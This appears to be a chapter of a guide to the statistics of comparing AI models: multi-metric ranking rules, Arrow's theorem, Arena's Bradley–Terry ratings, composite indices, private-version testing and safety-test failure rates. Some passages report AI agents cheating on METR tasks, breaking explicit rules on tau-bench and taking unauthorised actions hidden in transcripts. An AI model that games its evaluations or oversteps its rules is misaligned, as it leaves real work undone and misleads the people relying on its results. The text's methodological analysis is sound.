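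Requiring significance on every metric lowers power. If each of three independent tests has 80% power, the chance that all three are significant is 0.8³, or 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 50% more items, or about 70% more with five metrics. The loss of power is smaller if the metrics are positively correlated.

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, call this rule very conservative. They contrast it with the looser rule that *PerfArena* uses, under which one significant lead is enough if there is no significant loss. With *k* uncorrelated metrics and two equal systems, the chance that the looser rule prefers A is

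0.975ᵏ − 0.95ᵏ

This is 6.9% for three metrics and 10.7% for five, and B has the same chance.

### Keeping every model that no other beats

An analyst can discard only the clearly inferior models instead of choosing one winner. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. This rule requires no weights, only agreement about whether higher or lower values are better on each metric.

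The Pareto front often contains too many models to be useful. Among ten models compared on three uncorrelated metrics, it contains about five on average, and with five metrics it contains about eight. The front is usually smaller when the metrics are positively correlated.

Chance can also remove a good model from the Pareto front. With three uncorrelated metrics, one of two equally good systems will score higher on all three a quarter of the time. A safer procedure is to discard a model only if a competitor is significantly better on every metric, after correcting for the number of competitors.

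### Generalised stochastic dominance

Generalised stochastic dominance can shorten the list of candidate models without fixing exact weights for the metrics. It compares the whole spread of each model's results across datasets. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four datasets and two metrics, accuracy and speed.

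| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Y | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Neither model is better on every dataset. But Y's four results are the same as X's in a different order, except that Y has "0.99, slow" where X has "0.96, slow". Anyone who likes accuracy and speed should therefore expect a better result from Y on a dataset drawn at random, however they trade one against the other. (A user who cares mainly about dataset 4 should still choose X.)

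More formally, a utility function gives each combination of scores a single value. Y dominates X if Y's average utility is at least as high as X's under every utility function that meets two conditions:

- A result that is better on some metrics and worse on none has a higher utility.
- Where the size of a difference is meaningful, as with accuracy, larger improvements add more utility than smaller ones. For ordered categories such as "slow" and "fast", only the order counts.

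The second condition distinguishes the method from ordinary stochastic dominance. If the size of a difference is meaningful on every metric, the only utility functions that meet both conditions over the full range of scores are weighted sums. Y then dominates X whenever its average is at least as high on each metric, which is the same comparison used to find the Pareto front from average scores. The method is therefore most useful when some metrics are ordered categories, such as risk levels.

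Jansen and colleagues' 2023 paper tests for dominance with a permutation test:

1. Find the utility function that is least favourable to Y, and compute Y's average utility minus X's under it. This is the test statistic, and a standard optimisation method called linear programming can find it.
2. Pool both models' results from all the datasets and divide them at random into two groups of equal size.
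3. Recompute the statistic as if the groups were the two models' results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The result is significant at the 0.05 level if the real statistic is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

The paper also describes the shuffle as swapping the two models' results on each dataset, which is different from pooling all the results and dividing them into two equal groups. With ten datasets, there are 1,024 ways to swap and 184,756 ways to divide the pool. Swapping seems better for models tested on the same datasets because it keeps the two results from each dataset paired, as the approximate randomisation test does.

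The null hypothesis is that X dominates Y. A significant result therefore shows that X does not dominate Y, but it does not prove that Y dominates X, because it is possible that neither dominates the other.

In simulations with seven systems and two metrics, Jansen and colleagues found that their test recovered the true order at least as well as requiring a significant improvement on every metric. Each of the 12 scenarios had only 25 runs, so small differences between the methods are uncertain.

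Their 2024 paper uses the same test to check whether a model belongs to the set of models that no competitor dominates. The analyst tests the model against each competitor and requires every result to be significant. Each test can again use the full 5% level. If only some results are significant, the analyst can still claim that those competitors do not dominate the model, provided each test used a significance level of 5% divided by the number of competitors.

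The 2024 paper applied this to seven older classification methods on 80 datasets, using accuracy and two categories of computing time as metrics. No method was worse than another on every dataset, so a Pareto front defined dataset by dataset kept all seven. Generalised stochastic dominance kept only three. One of the other four, a support vector machine, was significantly undominated by four of its six competitors. Jansen and colleagues calculated that this result would hold if up to seven of the 80 datasets were unrepresentative in an arbitrary way.

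### Weighted averages

A weighted average always produces a complete ranking, but the ranking depends on the scales and weights. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy and an average judge rating of 6.0 out of 10, while model B has 74% and 7.5.

| Way of combining the scores | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, rating out of 10 | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| Equal weights, rating out of 100 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| 80% accuracy and 20% rating, rating out of 100 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

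Converting the rating to the same 100-point scale as accuracy puts B ahead. A then leads again only if accuracy has more than 71% of the weight.

Some tables rescale each metric so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. The order of A and B can then depend on which other models are in the table. A and B tie if they are the only two. Adding a model with 50% accuracy and a rating of 6.5 puts B ahead by 0.90 to 0.50. Adding one with 77% accuracy and a rating of 1.0 instead puts A ahead by 0.88 to 0.50.

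Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how much such changes could affect real rankings. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's correct answers with random labels. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard that averages six tasks, the most disruptive combination they found reversed the order of 54% of model pairs. This is an extreme case because it could nearly remove a task from the average. When every task kept at least half of its correct labels, at most 13% of pairs were reversed.

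If the analyst fixes the weights in advance, the weighted average is a single metric and needs only one test. The randomisation test recomputes this average after each shuffle. The result supports a claim only about the average under those weights.

Users may reasonably want different weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) therefore defines a benchmark by a set of scores for each model and a family of weights that users may request. With two metrics on fixed scales, the gap between A and B changes linearly with the weight. An analyst who considers any accuracy weight from 50% to 80% reasonable therefore needs to test only 50% and 80%. If A is significantly better at both, it is better throughout the range, and each test can use the full 5% level. In the example above, B leads at 50% and A leads at 80%, so the better choice depends on the weight the user wants.

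### Combining rankings

Ranking the models on each metric and combining the ranks avoids the problem of scales. A common method is the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats another on a randomly chosen metric. If A beats B on three of five metrics, A's mean win rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. Now add a third model, C, that is worse than B on every metric.

| | Without C | With C |
|---|---|---|
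| Order on three metrics | A, B | A, B, C |
| Order on the other two | B, A | B, C, A |
| Mean win rate of A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean win rate of B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Mean win rate of C | | 0.2 |

B now leads A by 0.7 to 0.6, although neither model's scores have changed, because B beats C on all five metrics and A beats C on only three. Benavoli and colleagues found the same weakness in average ranks when comparing systems across datasets.

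In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found that adding a model can reverse the order of others in real results from HELM, a large collection of language model tests. They ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third, but it fell to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, when they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

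Majority voting avoids this problem by comparing two models at a time. A beats B if it is better on more metrics, regardless of how C scores. Lower is better for time and length. But the results can form a cycle, as they did on MMLU's formal logic questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Time, in seconds | Answer length, in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
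| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so voting gives no consistent order. Voting also ignores the size of each difference, so GPT-3.5's advantage of 0.17 bytes counts for as much as GPT-4's advantage of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some such flaw. In benchmark terms, suppose there are at least three models and at least two metrics, and each metric ranks all the models. No method can meet all four of these conditions:

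- It produces a complete and consistent overall ranking from any combination of rankings.
- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two models.
- No single metric always determines the overall order.

The mean win rate fails the third condition, majority voting fails the first, and using one main metric fails the fourth. A user may still have good reasons to choose a model by its accuracy, although failing the fourth condition would be unacceptable in an election, where every voter has a right to be heard.

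Arrow's theorem does not cover weighted averages, because they use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. But weighted averages avoid the theorem's conclusion only if the scales and weights are justified.

### When majority voting works

Arrow's first condition requires a method to work for any possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because real metrics follow patterns. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if either of these patterns holds:

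- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models fit along a line, such as from small to large, and each metric has a favourite point on it. Models rank lower the further they are from that point in either direction.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models divides into two groups, and every metric ranks one group entirely above or entirely below the other. Different metrics may put different groups on top.

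A third pattern, in which any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models, works with an even number of metrics too.

On MMLU's questions about human ageing, for example, a different model came first on each of the three metrics, which were accuracy, time and length. But the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wasn't last on any of them, so the rankings were single-peaked with that model in the middle. It beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

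Gordienko and colleagues checked how often these patterns occurred with 83 sets of models on the 57 MMLU subjects. The table shows their results for three metrics at a time.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

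These figures are less reassuring than they look. The accuracy metrics are all versions of exact match, so they nearly always agree. When two of them are combined with the efficiency metric, the majority result simply counts accuracy twice. With only one accuracy metric, about a fifth of the cases had no consistent ranking. Most of the sets were also small. Of the 83 sets, 60 contained only three to five models, and the patterns are less common in larger sets.

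If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other one. If there isn't one, they recommend the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine learning tests, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. In all but one of the remaining 19, this group was smaller than the full set of models.

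### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks whose tasks rank models more differently also have less stable overall rankings. They measured this difference, which they call diversity, from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated. The most disruptive reweighting of tasks reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16, and 54% on OpenLLM, which had a diversity of 0.82. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96.

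The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, for benchmarks that use mean win rates. For these, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would change their order. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks, some model moved at least half the length of that group. These moves could be small. Seven of the benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and a move of two places was enough. The Python package *BenchBench* (Social Foundations of Computation, 2024) computes diversity and sensitivity for other benchmarks.

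Changing the weights on tasks can change the overall ranking of models only if the tasks rank the models differently. When the ranking does depend on the weights, publishing the separate scores is better than removing the tasks that disagree, because the disagreement may be what a user most needs to know.

### Choosing representative metrics

Duplicate metrics can dominate a vote or an average, so the choice of metrics matters as much as the rule for combining them. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes two standards for selecting a small set of metrics from a larger one.

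Positional representation requires the selected metrics to reflect each model's strengths. The analyst chooses a group size. If it is 10, a model that ranks first on 23 of 100 metrics must also rank first on at least two of the selected ones. The same rule applies to ranking in the top two, the top three and so on.

Positional proportionality also prevents exaggeration by requiring the share of selected metrics that rank a model in the top *r* to be within *ε* of the share in the full set, for every model and every *r*. Under any rank-based points system scaled from 0 to 1, each model's average score on the selected metrics is then within *ε* of its average on the full set. Two models can still swap places if their averages on the full set are less than 2*ε* apart.

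The number of metrics needed for positional proportionality is at most

ln(2*m*) / *ε*²

for *m* models. With 120 models and *ε* = 0.1, this gives about 550, which is no help for a benchmark such as BIG-bench, where Procaccia and colleagues studied 141 metrics. But the formula covers the worst case. By searching the actual rankings, they found selections smaller than BIG-bench's official short version, which has 24 metrics, that also met a stricter standard.

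Neither standard corrects a biased starting set of metrics. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that a type of metric overrepresented in the full set will also be overrepresented in the selection. For example, four versions of exact match would still have four times the influence of one. Their method can also require a minimum number of metrics from each category, but someone has to define the categories.

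### Uncertainty in the final choice

A combined ranking doesn't show how uncertain the underlying scores are. Suppose A beats B on three of five metrics, but one of those leads is only one standard error wide. If the other four results are secure, about 16% of bootstrap resamples will reverse that lead and make B the overall winner.

An analyst can use the bootstrap to estimate how often each model would win under any decision rule. The analyst resamples the test items, using the same resampled items for every model and metric, then applies the rule to each new set of scores and counts the share of resamples each model wins. Gordienko and colleagues did this for majority voting with accuracy, time and length. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of resamples, and the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. These averages exclude cases that had no consistent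 ranking before resampling.

A share of 87.1% does not mean an 87.1% chance that the model is really the best. The resamples come from the same items that made it the winner, so any luck in the original scores carries over.

A ranking on one metric or a fixed weighted average can give each model a range of ranks instead of a single place. Among ten models, a model that is significantly worse than two others and significantly better than five ranks between third and fifth. With a Bonferroni correction across all 45 pairs, the chance that any of the ten ranges is wrong is at most 5%.

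### When there is no overall winner

Neither of two models is the overall winner when each is significantly better on a metric that matters and reasonable users would weight those metrics differently. For example, of Yeh's two methods for finding grammatical relations, one had higher recall and a higher F-score, but someone who needs few false positives could reasonably choose the other for its higher precision.

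An inconclusive result is different, because more items could resolve it.

A user who has to choose immediately can do so without a statistically significant result. If two models cost the same and a mistake in either direction would be equally harmful, the user can sensibly choose the model that scores higher under their own weights, even when p is 0.4. The 5% standard is for publishing a claim that one model is better. When there is a real trade-off, the most useful claim is often conditional. In the earlier example, A is better for users who give accuracy more than 71% of the weight, and B is better for everyone else.

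## Reading capability leaderboards and composite scores

A model's rank on any public leaderboard depends on what is counted and how the results are combined, and these choices can affect the rank more than chance does. Arena (2026) ranks models by users' votes on everyday chat. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's highest-ranked model in mid-November was 23rd. But in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability benchmarks.

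### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Visitors to Arena vote for one of two anonymous answers or for a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400) )

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. Two models can be rated on the same scale even if voters never compared them directly. If A beats C in 75% of votes, its odds against C are 3 to 1, and if B beats C in 60%, its odds are 1.5 to 1. The rating model then predicts odds of 2 to 1 for A against B, or a 67% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 rating points.

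A small rating gap makes very little difference to a user. By this formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Argon in 51% of votes. It would beat Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is rated 29 points lower, in 54%, even though Arena lists a median cost per task of $0.05 for Carbon and $0.01 for Flash.

Arena gives a 95% interval for each rating. The table shows some entries from mid-November.

| Rank | Company | Rating | Votes | Rank spread |
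|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 23 | OpenAI | 1485 ± 4 | 43,925 | 13–34 |

An interval's width depends mainly on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the margin on either side is about 681/√*n* points for *n* votes, which gives 10.4 for the leader and 4.7 for the runner-up. The four-point gap between them has a p-value of about 0.5. Detecting a true seven-point lead with 80% power would take about 39,000 votes for each model.

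The rank spread is the range of ranks a model could hold. Arena calculates a model's best possible rank by counting the models whose whole interval is above that model's interval, then adding one. It calculates the worst possible rank by counting every model whose interval extends above the bottom of the given model's interval. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

This is a stricter standard than a significance test. The second and third models in the table count as tied, but if their errors are independent, the p-value for their 11-point gap is about 0.006. Some strictness is reasonable on a list with hundreds of models, where readers can make thousands of comparisons. OpenAI's gap of 41 points behind the leader is over seven standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain its low position. Arena measures which answers its visitors prefer, while capability benchmarks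 mostly measure correctness.

### What Arena's intervals leave out

Arena's intervals cover the error from a limited number of votes. They don't show whether Arena's visitors and prompts resemble a particular company's users and work. The basic Bradley–Terry model also treats every vote as independent, although one person can cast many.

Presentation affects votes too. Arena (formerly LMArena) has publicly released its ranking software, which can adjust ratings for an answer's style. Meta's best model ranked third on a list with this adjustment and seventh on a list without it. The lists are from different dates, so the adjustment may not explain the whole difference.

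Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could appear stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results. Arena's software now reweights the votes, and according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), this keeps ratings unbiased however often each model appears. But even with reweighting, a rating based on fewer votes is less certain. The leader in mid-November had far fewer votes than its closest rivals, so its rating was the least certain of the top six.

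### Removing two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Because trying every combination would take far too long, its method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ratings to confirm the change. Because of this check, every reversal it reports is real, though it can miss a fragile ranking.

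In a dataset from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Surprising results have more influence on ratings under the Bradley–Terry model. A language model's rating falls nearly twice as much when it loses to an opponent it had a 95% chance of beating as when it loses an even match.

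| Dataset | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. That may be right, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. In a contest between two models with *n* votes, removing about *z*√*n* of the leader's wins erases a lead of *z* standard errors. Erasing a lead of two standard errors therefore requires removing 2% of the votes if there are 10,000, but only 0.2% if there are a million. Larger datasets look more fragile by this measure even when the evidence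 for the lead is equally strong.

The Chatbot Arena result adds little to an ordinary significance test, which would also have shown that the top two models were practically tied. The method is more informative when a lead is statistically significant. Huang and colleagues found arenas where bootstrap intervals put one model alone in first place, but it no longer held first place alone after they removed a small share of votes.

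Such a lead is vulnerable to bad votes. Suppose two equally good models receive 100,000 votes, and 1% come from people who always choose A. If the other votes split evenly, A wins 50.5% overall, with a p-value of 0.002. More votes with the same 1% bias would make this false lead look even more certain. Random careless votes are less of a problem because they shrink every gap without favouring either model. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that nobody can know what a voter was thinking, and that some may have clicked the wrong button.

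### Testing many versions in private

A developer can also gain an advantage by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Arena votes on 243 models. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and found that a few large companies did most of this testing.

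*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports a test in which two identical copies of one model received Arena ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margin of error on each rating was about 20 points, so the 17-point gap has a p-value of about 0.27 and is consistent with chance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this point in Arena's defence, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy ratings benefits even if the difference between them is pure chance.

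The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, though the paper's summary gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objects that the simulation's variance was arbitrary and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports the lower figure if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings is too high by an average of 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points.

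However, versions are rarely equally good. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, they were rated 1,097 and 1,059, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03. Suppose 27 versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each receives 3,000 votes. The best observed rating would be about 24 points above the average version's true rating, with about 17 points due to a real advantage and 7 due to luck.

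New votes remove the luck but not the real advantage, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. But the advantage may be specific to LMArena. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. Someone who assumed the ordinary release would perform equally well could have been misled.

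Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on Arena itself. (Neither side is disinterested. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena.)

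Arena's April 2026 policy allows any developer to test multiple versions of a model, subject to capacity. If a model was tested privately before release, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good way to correct a rating that was high by luck, but the policy does not require developers to publish the ratings of versions they discard. The policy also sets a minimum of only 1,000 votes, which would give a margin of error of about 22 points. Arena says it usually collects more.

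### Two composite indices with different leaders

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on selected benchmarks. The Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability with item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for the difficulty of each test.

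Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, give the standard equation, which they apply to individual questions:

*p* = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)) )

As in the mixed model described earlier, the chance of a correct answer, *p*, depends on the model's ability, *θ*, and the question's difficulty, *b*. The added slope, *a*, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's index uses a similar curve with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

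This makes it possible to compare models that have taken different benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, both with a slope of 1. Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 80%, which implies an ability of 1.39. Model Y takes only the hard one and scores 40%, which implies an ability of 1.59. Y therefore ranks higher, although a plain average of the available scores would put X far ahead. An index based on averages needs every model to take the same benchmarks.

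The estimate for Y assumes that its result on one hard benchmark reflects its general ability. If Y's developer had trained it specifically for that kind of task, and it would otherwise have scored 30%, its ability would be only 1.15, below X's. A developer that publishes only its best results could benefit from this assumption.

The two methods can also disagree when every model has taken every benchmark. Suppose A scores 60% and 80% on two equally long benchmarks, while B scores 66% and 70%. A leads on the plain average, 70% to 68%. But if the slope of the first benchmark is twice that of the second, the standard method of fitting the equation gives the first benchmark twice the weight, and B ranks higher. An item response model derives its weights from the data, whereas someone has to choose them for an ordinary weighted average. This makes the model's weights less arbitrary, but not necessarily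 closer to what a user needs.

To explain why the two indices had different leaders in September, an analyst should first check that both had scored both models. The analyst can then recalculate both rankings using only the benchmarks the indices share. If the disagreement disappears, the other benchmarks caused it. Otherwise, applying the same weights to both indices will show whether the weighting did. Bootstrapping the items can then show whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would explain. Missing scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Vellum's comparison of four models, Astra already had a lower Intelligence Index score than three of Anthropic's models, although it led them on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that the choice of benchmarks also matters.

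### How much one number can hold

Arena's ratings and both indices place every model on a single scale. This works fairly well for comparing a weak model with a strong one, because strong models tend to do better on most tests, but less well for comparing the leaders with each other. Suppose one general ability explains 80% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, and the scores of all models have a standard deviation of 20 points. The remaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 points, so two leading models with the same general ability could easily differ by 10 points on that benchmark.

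Hofmann and colleagues found direct evidence that a single scale loses information. They fitted item response models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. A separate ability scale for each benchmark worked better than a single scale for all six, and better than item response models with several abilities at once. Their experiments tracked fairly small language models during training, so the loss could be larger or smaller for today's leading models.

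### When the test setup decides the result

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 37-point difference is far larger than the harness effects described earlier for programming tasks.

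Both scores are valid because they belong to different systems. The standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score is more relevant to a customer who will use the same OpenAI features, but comparing it with a rival's score on the standard harness would be unfair, since the rival might also improve with a harness designed for it.

A scoring rule can have an equally large effect. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

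The estimates are so far apart partly because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of tasks that take *t* hours, its horizon is

*h* = *t* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Hypothetical success rates of 40%, 80% and 95% on 16-hour tasks would give horizons of about 11, 64 and 304 hours. Going from 80% to 95% adds 240 hours, although it changes the outcome of only 15 tasks in 100. When success rates are high, a few disputed attempts can therefore change the horizon greatly. Any horizon far longer than the longest tasks in the test is an extrapolation.

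A confidence interval around any one of METR's three estimates would not account for the uncertainty about how to treat cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants to delegate work, because a task with a faked result still needs doing. Discarding attempts that involve cheating is harder to defend if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, because doing so would remove many of its likely failures.

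### Reliability and accuracy

Two systems with the same average score can behave very differently in use. Suppose one system always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 30, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task. Both have an accuracy of 70%. If each task is run five times, the consistent system solves 70 tasks on all five runs, but the unpredictable one solves only about 17 on all five, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168. An operator can also learn which 30 tasks the consistent system fails and avoid giving it those.

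Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the submission quoted earlier on the limits of accuracy, describes a study of this problem. The researchers ran each task five times with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and measured four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
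- **Robustness:** whether the agent still works when the wording of a request changes, data arrives in another format or a tool fails.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks explicit rules, and how much harm results.

Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults such as tool timeouts well, yet failed when a request was only reworded. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

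These findings are a good reason to measure reliability separately, but the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the researchers combined their measures. A ten-point rise in accuracy is not equivalent to a ten-point rise in a reliability score. Consistency is also related to accuracy, because a system that fails every task is perfectly consistent. Comparing consistency between systems with similar accuracy would avoid this problem.

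Faulty benchmarks can also distort reliability scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident. When the researchers removed τ-bench tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

### Reading a developer's results table

NIST published a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guide describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. The guide is mainly for people who run evaluations, but it also suggests what readers should look for in a developer's results table.

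1. **Does the benchmark match the claim?** The draft asks evaluators to define an objective before choosing benchmarks. A lead on Arena supports a claim about what its users prefer in conversation, but not a claim about programming.
2. **Did every model have the same setup?** Footnotes often give the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts. If the developer ran its own model but copied its rivals' scores from their websites, the setups probably differ. A footnote saying that a score is the best of several attempts is especially important. A model with a 50% chance on every task would score about 94% if it needed only one success in four attempts.
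3. **How large is the error?** The draft names both data noise and prediction noise, and an error bar based only on reruns leaves out the first. If there is no error bar but the table gives the number of items, Wang's rule of thumb gives a rough standard error for the lead. With a score of 80% on 200 items this is 2.8 points, so a lead of less than about 5.5 points could be due to chance.
4. **Did anyone check the outputs?** The draft includes advice on finding bugs in an evaluation. The developer should state how it treated cheating, refusals, failed requests and faulty questions.
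5. **Can outsiders repeat the analysis?** The draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, which would allow a paired test. It treats publishing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts matter most for agents, because a correct final result can hide a broken rule or an unauthorised action.
6. **Does the wording go further than the evidence?** The draft calls for qualified claims. For Astra's lead on DeepSWE, that would be "scored 1.4 points higher on these 113 tasks, with one harness".

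Comparing the table with the developer's previous one can also show which benchmarks are missing. The developer may have dropped a benchmark because leading models now solve nearly all of it, or because the new model did worse on it. An independent score for the new model on that benchmark can help distinguish these explanations.

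## Comparing how often models fail safety tests

Developers' results tables often include safety tests, which count events such as a model answering a dangerous request or acting outside its instructions. These failures can be rare, and a single one may do far more harm than a wrong answer to a mathematics question. A test large enough to compare two models' accuracy may therefore provide little information about how often they fail dangerously.

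### What zero failures can show

Suppose a model has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that fails none of 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

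Even a low failure rate produces failures when many people use a model. If each use independently has probability *p* of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 1,000 uses, that chance is 63%.

| Trials | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure | Chance of a failure in 1,000 uses, at the no-failure limit |
|---|---|---|---|
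| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 9.5% |

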